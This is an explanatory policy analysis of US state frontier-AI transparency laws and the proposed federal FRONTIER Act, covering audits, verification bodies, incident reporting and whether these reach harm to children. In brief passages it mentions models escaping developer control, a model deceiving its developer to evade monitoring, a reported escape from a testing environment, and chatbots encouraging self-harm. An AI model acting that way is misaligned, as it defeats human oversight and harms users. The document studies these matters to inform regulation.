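# Federal transparency and independent audits for frontier AI developers, and whether they can protect children

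## What transparency duties and safety audits are

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies training the largest general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage serious risks and to report dangerous incidents to the state. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since 2025, and the newest of these laws also requires companies to hire an outsider to check their conduct. The FRONTIER Act, a federal version now before Congress, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

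A legislature can try to protect people from AI products with a harm-specific rule or a general framework. A harm-specific rule might forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors, and a court would then only have to establish whether a company had done so. A general framework leaves the method to the company, which must assess the danger, write and publish a plan to address it, carry out the plan and let somebody check. Legislators wrote the existing frameworks with mass-casualty disasters in mind. People disagree about whether the same duties could also protect children, and those on both sides use "audit" to mean quite different things.

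### The five parts of a transparency and audit regime

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

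The other duties depend on the safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The act sets no thresholds itself, but if a developer fails to follow its framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer must publish the framework on its website but may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. It must give a reason for such cuts and keep the full text for five years.

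Frontier developers also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Every developer lists facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York accepts a system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish at launch, in place of a separate report.

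A developer must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If death or serious injury is imminent, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports, but they cannot read companies' reports, because the act exempts these from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year.

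Whistleblower protection gives regulators a source inside the company. Illinois forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and who report to the authorities a violation or a specific danger arising from catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers there must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

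The fifth part, the outside audit, exists so far only in Illinois. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and copy nothing. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls, which in practice means who is responsible for safety and whether they have the authority to act. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins, the state emergency management agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy, so the auditor is normally the only outsider who sees all the unredacted material.

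### Four activities that share the name "audit"

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) complained that people often use terms such as auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance as synonyms. Bogen proposed asking what each exercise is for. To see how far the purposes differ, suppose a developer's framework commits it to measure, before every release, how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen more dangerous, and to hold the model back if the score passes a stated threshold.

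Testing a model means putting the questions to it and scoring the answers. A specialist laboratory that runs the pathogen test learns about the model but not about how the company behaves. How a test should be run also depends on its aim. Bogen points out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, needs a broad mix of people who are free to test as they choose if the goal is to discover unforeseen harms. Checking a known safeguard may call for specialists with fixed definitions and protocols.

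In a compliance audit, the auditor checks the company's records to see whether the test took place before the release, whether the score was below the threshold, and whether the responsible executive saw it. The auditor could do this without using the model. The Illinois audit is of this kind.

In an adequacy assessment, an auditor judges whether the plan was good enough, including whether the test was hard enough, the threshold was sensible and the safeguards would stop a determined user. Obernolte and Trahan proposed checks of both compliance and adequacy in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence, would have confirmed compliance every six months and also judged whether the developer's mitigation of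 catastrophic risk was adequate.

Certification means that a product has been found to meet a fixed standard, and it is sometimes required before the product can be sold. The UL safety mark on an electric kettle is a familiar example. No American frontier AI law sets up a system like this. The June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency the power to block a release, as Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC*. New York bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners and contact persons, and filing it involves no assessment of the model.

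The difference between compliance and adequacy matters most for what follows, because a developer that faithfully carries out a weak plan passes a compliance audit. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on companies' books in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The comparison is fair enough for compliance audits, which check conduct against a written text. It is weaker for testing and for judging adequacy. Accountants have settled rules for what sound books look like, whereas the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend as notoriously hard to build, and finds little agreement on which risks are key.

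### Catastrophic risk and harm to a single user

All three state laws organise their duties around catastrophic risk, and they define it in nearly the same words. In New York's version the developer's model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

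- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Harms to individual users mostly fall outside this definition. They affect people one at a time, during ordinary use of a product that is working more or less as its maker intended. The harms to children that worry legislators are of this kind. A chatbot may encourage self-harm by supplying methods, by agreeing with a child that there is no other way out, or by advising against telling a parent. Sexual content and exploitation range from sexual role-play with a minor to the use of image generators to turn photographs of real children into abuse material. Emotional dependence builds over weeks, and each message may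 look harmless on its own. The child comes to prefer the chatbot to friends and family, and the product may encourage this by flattering the child or reproaching them when they try to leave. The company may also misuse what a child has confided, such as by using it for advertising or for training without proper consent.

Suppose that over a year a chatbot encouraged sixty teenagers in different towns to injure themselves, and they did. More than fifty people would be injured, but not in a single incident, and encouraging a user hardly fits any of the three listed kinds of conduct. The framework, the risk assessments and most of the incident reporting depend on the same definition. A developer could therefore meet every duty in the RAISE Act and publish nothing about children, except perhaps a minimum age in its restrictions on use.

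Scope is a separate obstacle. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only license or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Whatever its app does, a start-up that sells a companion app to teenagers and rents the model behind it does not have to give the state a framework or a report under the act.

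Congress has so far addressed children's safety mostly in other bills. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five major federal proposals on chatbots, and Zweifel-Keegan was not surprised that the June draft left out children's safety, because a House committee was already working on a separate package. Some state bills, including Utah's HB 286 and Illinois's SB 3261, instead add a child protection plan to frontier developers' duties.

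### How the state laws grew

California was first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish information and submit reports, but not to undergo audits. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The bill's sponsors dropped this requirement in response to opposition and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

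New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and brought it close to California's law. The amended act does not require audits. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but Latham & Watkins classifies this as a commitment that the developer defines for itself.

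Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. Each large frontier developer must commission an independent compliance audit every year. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The table draws on the comparison by Latham & Watkins.

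| Law | Duties begin | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days (24 hours if the danger is imminent) | None | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours (24 hours if the danger is imminent) | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 for the disclosure statement; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit | 72 hours (24 hours if the danger is imminent) | Annual compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

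CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. Massachusetts may be an exception. On July 24, 2026, its Senate passed an economic development bill that includes frontier AI rules. An amendment to those rules, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require both a compliance audit and something much closer to an adequacy assessment. Both requirements would start on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

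The annual compliance audit would closely follow the Illinois model. A large developer would also publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and renew it at least every 180 days. An outside evaluator would have to examine the models themselves, including the most capable ones. An evaluation would start within 30 days of each risk report, and at least once every 120 days. The evaluator would judge the rigour of the developer's methods and state openly where it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the findings, with redactions only on the permitted grounds.

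The Massachusetts bill may not pass. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version has no AI provisions, negotiators were still deadlocked in early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the session ends on January 5, 2027. One of the bill's minor clauses bears directly on children. It would have the attorney general study whether to license evaluators who check AI models against best practice for preventing personal injury and other harms too small to count as catastrophic. The clause requires only a study, but a state government would have to consider whether outside assessment can work for everyday harms.

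## What the FRONTIER Act would require, and which harms it reaches

The FRONTIER Act would put the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment into one federal law. Three House members from each party introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive companies' reports and license the organisations that judge whether safeguards are adequate.

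### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place developers in three tiers, each carrying all the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months, treat a company and its affiliates as one, and are reapplied on the first day of each month. AI spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI.

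| Tier | Test | Duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
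| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

Two invented companies illustrate the bill's size tiers. Northgate has trained several models above the computing threshold, earned $40 billion in three years and spent $55 billion on AI, so it is a very large developer. Millrace has trained one model above the threshold, earned $300 million in the same period and spent $2 billion on AI, so it is in the middle tier. The state laws would not treat Millrace as large, because their test is revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The federal test covers companies that spend heavily on AI before they earn much.

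Fernlight makes a companion app with millions of teenage users. It rents its model from Northgate and trains no models itself, so it would not fall into any of the bill's tiers, however much it earns. The bill would not require either company to explain how Fernlight's characters talk to a fourteen-year-old. If Fernlight downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it on romantic dialogue, lawyers could argue over its status, because the computing total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Even if the bill did cover Fernlight, the company would be in the bottom tier unless it also spent $1 billion on AI.

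The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

### Frameworks, audits and reports

Within a year of enactment, Millrace would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The required topics are close to New York's, but the bill goes further by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A federal minimum could matter a good deal for Millrace, which no IVO would assess, but how much depends on rules that have not been written yet.

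Millrace must also hire an outside auditor by the end of that year, and every year after that. The terms on access, fees and independence are nearly the same as Illinois's. If Millrace promised to run the pathogen test before every release but ran it a week after a launch, the auditor would report the deviation and the company's reason for it, and could recommend a change of procedure. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the records reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The audit itself carries no penalty, but the bill requires Millrace to follow its own framework, so the United States Attorney General could go to court over the late test.

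Within 30 days, Millrace must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. Risk-prevention mechanisms could be a broad category, covering the safeguards an outside reader would most want to examine. As in New York, the company must justify each cut and keep the removed text for five years. The bill is inconsistent about which officials may read that text. The audit clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only the redacted report, even on request, but the general redaction clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with cuts.

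Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers much the same ground as the one New York requires, except that all developers, not only large ones, must include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. Developers in the bottom tier are not required to have a framework, so they may have few or no results to report. Developers may not knowingly mislead readers of the report, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is a defence.

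The incident rules cover four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deadlines match those of New York and Illinois. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an event has happened. The 24-hour alert, for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, goes to a law enforcement agency. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Jay Obernolte's office, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to an AI system that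 had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. An escape like that would probably count as loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and every day it continues counts as a separate violation. If Millrace published its framework thirty days late, it could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports may also sue. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no route for reporting a violation.

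### The IVO cycle

Northgate, the largest of the three companies, needs an IVO as well as an ordinary auditor. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will recommend and check corrections, how it will keep pace with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may license the IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

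The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. That exception gives an IVO a good reason to report faults, though it may not be enough to offset the IVO's dependence on the company that hires it.

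Northgate's assessments could start as late as one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to do the work. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so if they took the full time and the Under Secretary licensed an IVO the same day, Northgate could wait until about eighteen months after enactment. ARI expects the market for private assessors to take years to develop.

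Once hired, the IVO may ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. Northgate may impose security and confidentiality rules only if it tailors them narrowly to protect trade secrets and business information, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to Northgate and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company has no chance to soften a draft before the government sees it.

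Suppose the IVO delivers a report on March 1 that finds Northgate's pathogen test too easy to show whether a model is dangerous, and recommends a harder one. The compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong, because Northgate ran the test when it had promised to. By March 15, Northgate must reply in writing with what it has done or intends to do. Within seven days of the reply, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, Northgate must send the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If an official thinks the redactions are excessive, the Under Secretary can read the full report and rule on them within 30 days.

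The bill does not punish Northgate for rejecting the harder test. Its listed offences include refusing access, missing a deadline and misleading the government, but not ignoring a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could close much of this gap, but the bill does not make clear what penalty would apply if a developer broke them. Without such a rule, the pressure on Northgate would come from publicity and an unfavourable opinion on file with the government.

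Between six-monthly reports, if a new capability makes an earlier finding unsafe to rely on, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report, and the company then has seven days to respond. The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the IVO concludes that inadequate safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

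If a catastrophe happened after a favourable assessment, the victims generally could not sue the IVO, because the bill gives a licensed IVO immunity under federal and state law for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The one exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even that claim fails if the IVO followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules. Immunity may persuade more organisations to assess models, but it leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment. The immunity does not cover Northgate or the auditor who carries out the annual compliance audit.

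### What counts as adequate

The IVO has to decide whether Northgate has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this test, an assessor has to estimate how likely and how large both the benefits and the harms would be.

A simple way to combine probability and magnitude is to multiply them. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is ten deaths a year. If doctors using the same model would save 200 lives a year, the benefits outweigh the risk and the safeguards are acceptable. A further safeguard might halve the risk at little cost, but on this reading Northgate would not need it, because the balance is already favourable. The outcome also depends on a probability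 that nobody can measure well. An assessor who put the chance of the attack at 1 in 100 would expect 1,000 deaths a year and find the safeguards unacceptable.

The bill does not require this calculation, and an assessor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The rules on minimum requirements for assessments might settle how to weigh outcomes, and might also define what counts as a benefit, which the bill does not. Saved lives would surely count, but the bill does not specify whether the developer's profits would, or whether an assessor should subtract smaller harms, such as those to children, before weighing the benefits against the catastrophic risk. However these questions are settled, a more useful model may carry more risk than a less useful one and still pass.

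ARI objects that companies with a strong incentive to release a model would make this cost-benefit judgment themselves. That is true at release, since no outsider has to approve a launch. It is less true afterwards, because a very large developer's IVO must make its own judgment and the government can intervene if the danger is imminent.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would apply to all three tiers, and an order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

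The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Before doing so, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. Once the order is issued, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if the developer took all ten days and the Secretary took all 30, the government would have about five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

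A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can set it aside on the usual administrative-law grounds, such as arbitrariness. No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully breaks one faces up to ten years in prison.

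Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. This limit applies only to restrictions based on that risk, so it would not stop an agency with other powers from acting against a chatbot that harmed children. The Secretary, however, could not use an emergency order for that purpose.

### Three cases against the definition

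The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows New York's. It keeps the thresholds, the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct: help with a weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or act of murder, assault, extortion or theft; and escape from control. Weapons include cyber weapons, and help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available. The risk must also be foreseeable and material.

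The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office gives the number of victims as "50+", but the bill sets the minimum at 51. The table applies each condition to three cases.

| Condition | One teenager's suicide after months of chatbot talk | Sexualised images of thousands of minors | Chemical attack that kills 60 schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model materially contributes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
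| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Single incident | Arguably | Usually not | Yes |
| Listed conduct | No | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |

One death is far below the bill's threshold, so the teenager's case would not qualify even if months of conversation materially contributed to the death, which the family and the company would probably argue over. The model's conduct does not fit the bill's categories either, because it supplied no weapon, and keeping up an intimate conversation is not escaping anyone's control. A prosecutor would be more likely to charge a person who encouraged a suicide with manslaughter or assisting suicide, neither of which the bill lists, than with murder.

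Thousands of sexualised images would involve more than enough victims to meet the bill's threshold, but their injuries might not count as serious. The bill does not define "serious injury". Its rules on urgent incident reports and on lawsuits against IVOs use the narrower phrase "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that serious psychological injury counts towards catastrophic risk. Even if a court agreed, the images would usually come from many users on many days rather than from a single incident. If one user made them all in a single batch, the harm would still not qualify, because making such images is not on the bill's list of conduct and a person, not an AI acting without human oversight, chose to make them. That would change only if an AI agent acting without human oversight used the images to blackmail children. This would be extortion, and it could qualify as a catastrophic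 risk if it seriously injured more than 50 children in a single incident.

Suppose that in the chemical attack, the model gave the attacker a step in making a nerve agent that no public source contained. The attack would then meet every condition in the definition. It would still meet them if all sixty victims were adults, because the definition does not mention age. The bill therefore protects children from catastrophic risk in the same way it protects everyone else. The attack would not qualify if the same step were available in a textbook, because the bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer has to plan for foreseeable dangers of this size even if no attack ever takes place.

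This definition would not cover the sixty teenagers in different towns whom a chatbot encouraged to injure themselves, and neither does New York's. The bill requires an incident in which the model does one of the listed things, and encouraging self-harm is not among them. Because the bill doesn't define "incident", a lawyer could argue that the release of the faulty model was a single incident with sixty victims, but the conduct would still not be on the list. The same would be true if there were six thousand victims, or if Congress deleted the word "single".

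### Which definitions would have to change

Much of the machinery could serve for children without alteration. The auditor's access, the ban on fees tied to results, the redaction rules, the 14-day and 7-day replies and the daily penalties have nothing to do with weapons. The limits come from the definitions, and changing one alone would not do:

- Catastrophic risk would need a companion term, perhaps "serious risk to minors". It would have to count harm that accumulates across many users, and to list such conduct as encouraging self-harm, sexual role-play with a minor, making sexualised images of children and fostering emotional dependence.
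- A frontier AI framework consists of protocols for catastrophic risks. Unless Congress widened it, a developer could leave children out, and an auditor might fairly treat any chapter the company added voluntarily as outside the audit.
- Critical safety incidents would have to include events such as a child's death or hospital admission after conversations with a chatbot. Congress would also have to decide how a company could know of one within 72 hours.
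- A substantial modification now means a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A romantic persona or a longer memory would hardly qualify, although either could change how attached a child becomes.
- The three tiers would need a fourth category for companies like Fernlight that run a product on somebody else's model.

The fourth category would probably make the most difference, because the company that designs the app sets the characters' personalities, the age checks and the reminders that bring a child back. California placed its duty on these companies in September 2026 with SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside child safety audits, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

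The standard of adequacy is a harder problem than any of these. If an IVO weighed a model's total benefits against its risks to children, the time that office workers saved could justify sexual conversations with thirteen-year-olds. Few legislators would accept that, so they would need a different test, such as whether the company had taken every reasonable step to protect minors, or whether the product did more good than harm to the children who used it. They would also have to decide whether to extend an IVO's immunity, which currently covers only catastrophic risks, to harms to children that it missed. Without that extension, parents could try to sue an IVO that had vouched for a chatbot's safety for children.

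### From the June draft to the end of the session

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published for comment on June 4, 2026 (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have required audits of the largest laboratories twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act moves the compliance audit from the IVO to an ordinary auditor, makes it annual and extends it to middle-tier companies such as Millrace, while the IVO still reports every six months. It also adds the emergency orders.

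The earlier draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's preemption clause is narrower but has no end date, and it exempts laws that protect minors.

Many groups that work on AI safety welcomed the new version, usually with reservations. Lori Trahan's office collected their statements within a week, and none of them mentions children. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but saw flaws in it and thought it would be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted clearer auditing provisions and a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Encode AI said that important issues remained. Andrew Freedman, who leads an organisation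 called Fathom, praised the IVOs in particular, arguing that competing verifiers could adapt to new technology faster than fixed rules. A sponsor's office tends to gather favourable opinions, so the reservations may be more informative than the praise.

OpenAI followed in September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said at a round table with lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

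Anthropic circulated its own draft among a few congressional offices. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, and that the department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk. The draft's thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

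Congress has done little with the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill that month and hoped to add language on keeping models contained. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills the same month. On September 29, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that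 includes a commitment to independent external auditors.

The bill was still a proposal in November 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming Democratic committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.

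## The case for one general framework that includes harm to children

In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that put harm to children into the same transparency law as catastrophic risk, as Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported. The bills would have required developers to plan for both dangers, publish what they found and report incidents of either kind. Much of the reasoning behind these bills came from people who were thinking about catastrophes, and some of it applies to harm to children better than the rest.

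### Why leave the method to the company

A legislature can write good safety rules only if it knows how models fail. Developers know far more about this than legislators do, because they run the tests and hold the records of users' conversations with chatbots. The law should therefore start by making developers disclose what they know. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request in 2025, made a similar argument about frontier models in general. It cited the example of tobacco companies, which had kept their own research on smoking from the public.

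The argument is, if anything, stronger for harm to children. No AI model is known to have helped start a pandemic, so developers and officials are both partly guessing about that danger. But a company with millions of teenage users can count how often they mention suicide and read what its chatbot replied. The argument only justifies disclosure, though. Once legislators have the information, they might decide that a narrow ban is the best response.

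In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that fixed rules go out of date too fast because methods of evaluating models become obsolete within months. Legislatures rarely amend a statute that quickly, so a law that prescribed a particular test would soon require an outdated one. Anthropic concluded that each of the largest developers should write and publish its own framework and certify that it was following it. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and models that act autonomously against their developers' intentions. The proposal did not mention children or require an outside audit.

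For children, the argument applies to methods more than to prohibitions. The best way to estimate a user's age or to test a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager will probably change every year, but a ban on sexual role-play with thirteen-year-olds would make as much sense in 2036 as it does now. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) makes the related complaint that many children's bills copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where Ambrose thinks they were ineffective. Ambrose prefers transparency and parental controls, but also wants safeguards targeted at documented harms, so the report supports only part of the case for a general framework.

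Narrow rules also may not cover new harms. A ban on AI companions for minors might not apply to a general assistant that a teenager uses for homework and then starts to confide in. A law that required companies to look for any foreseeable way their chatbots could injure a child would cover that assistant from the start. Similarly, the opening findings of Illinois's SB 3261 describe reports of catastrophic incidents as a way to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and the bill also requires reports about children. But a company tends to find the harms it tests for, and a broad duty gives it less guidance on what to test for than a narrow rule does.

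### Why put different harms in one law

Of the legislators, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, argued most directly from a child's death. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* reports that he told a committee in January 2026 about Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT had given him guidance. Fiefia said Raine had used a new version that the company rushed out to keep up with a competitor. He called the release "a business decision that put speed and market pressure ahead of safety".

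The general argument is that competition pushes companies to cut safety work before a release, and that this work might have prevented a disaster or the death of one child. A law that makes companies show their safety work before each release would therefore protect against both. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, raised both kinds of danger at an Illinois hearing in April. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that he cited lawsuits by at least seven families who had lost children to suicide, warnings from three leading developers that their models might help novices build biological weapons, and cyberattacks that AI had made possible.

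Wisor's examples show that the same companies face several dangers, but not that the dangers have one cause. The Raine case supports Fiefia's argument only if a slower release would have caught the fault, and careful testing might miss a fault that appears after months of conversation. Some harms to children may come from a product's design rather than from haste. A character designed to reproach children who log off could make them dependent even if the company tested it thoroughly and released it on schedule.

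The argument for a single audit draws most on the work of Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes that the law regulate large AI developers as companies, selected by criteria such as research spending, instead of imposing duties on each model above a computing threshold. A developer's security, internal use of models and decision-making affect safety whichever model it is working on. Ball and Ramakrishnan focused on the distinctive risks of frontier development.

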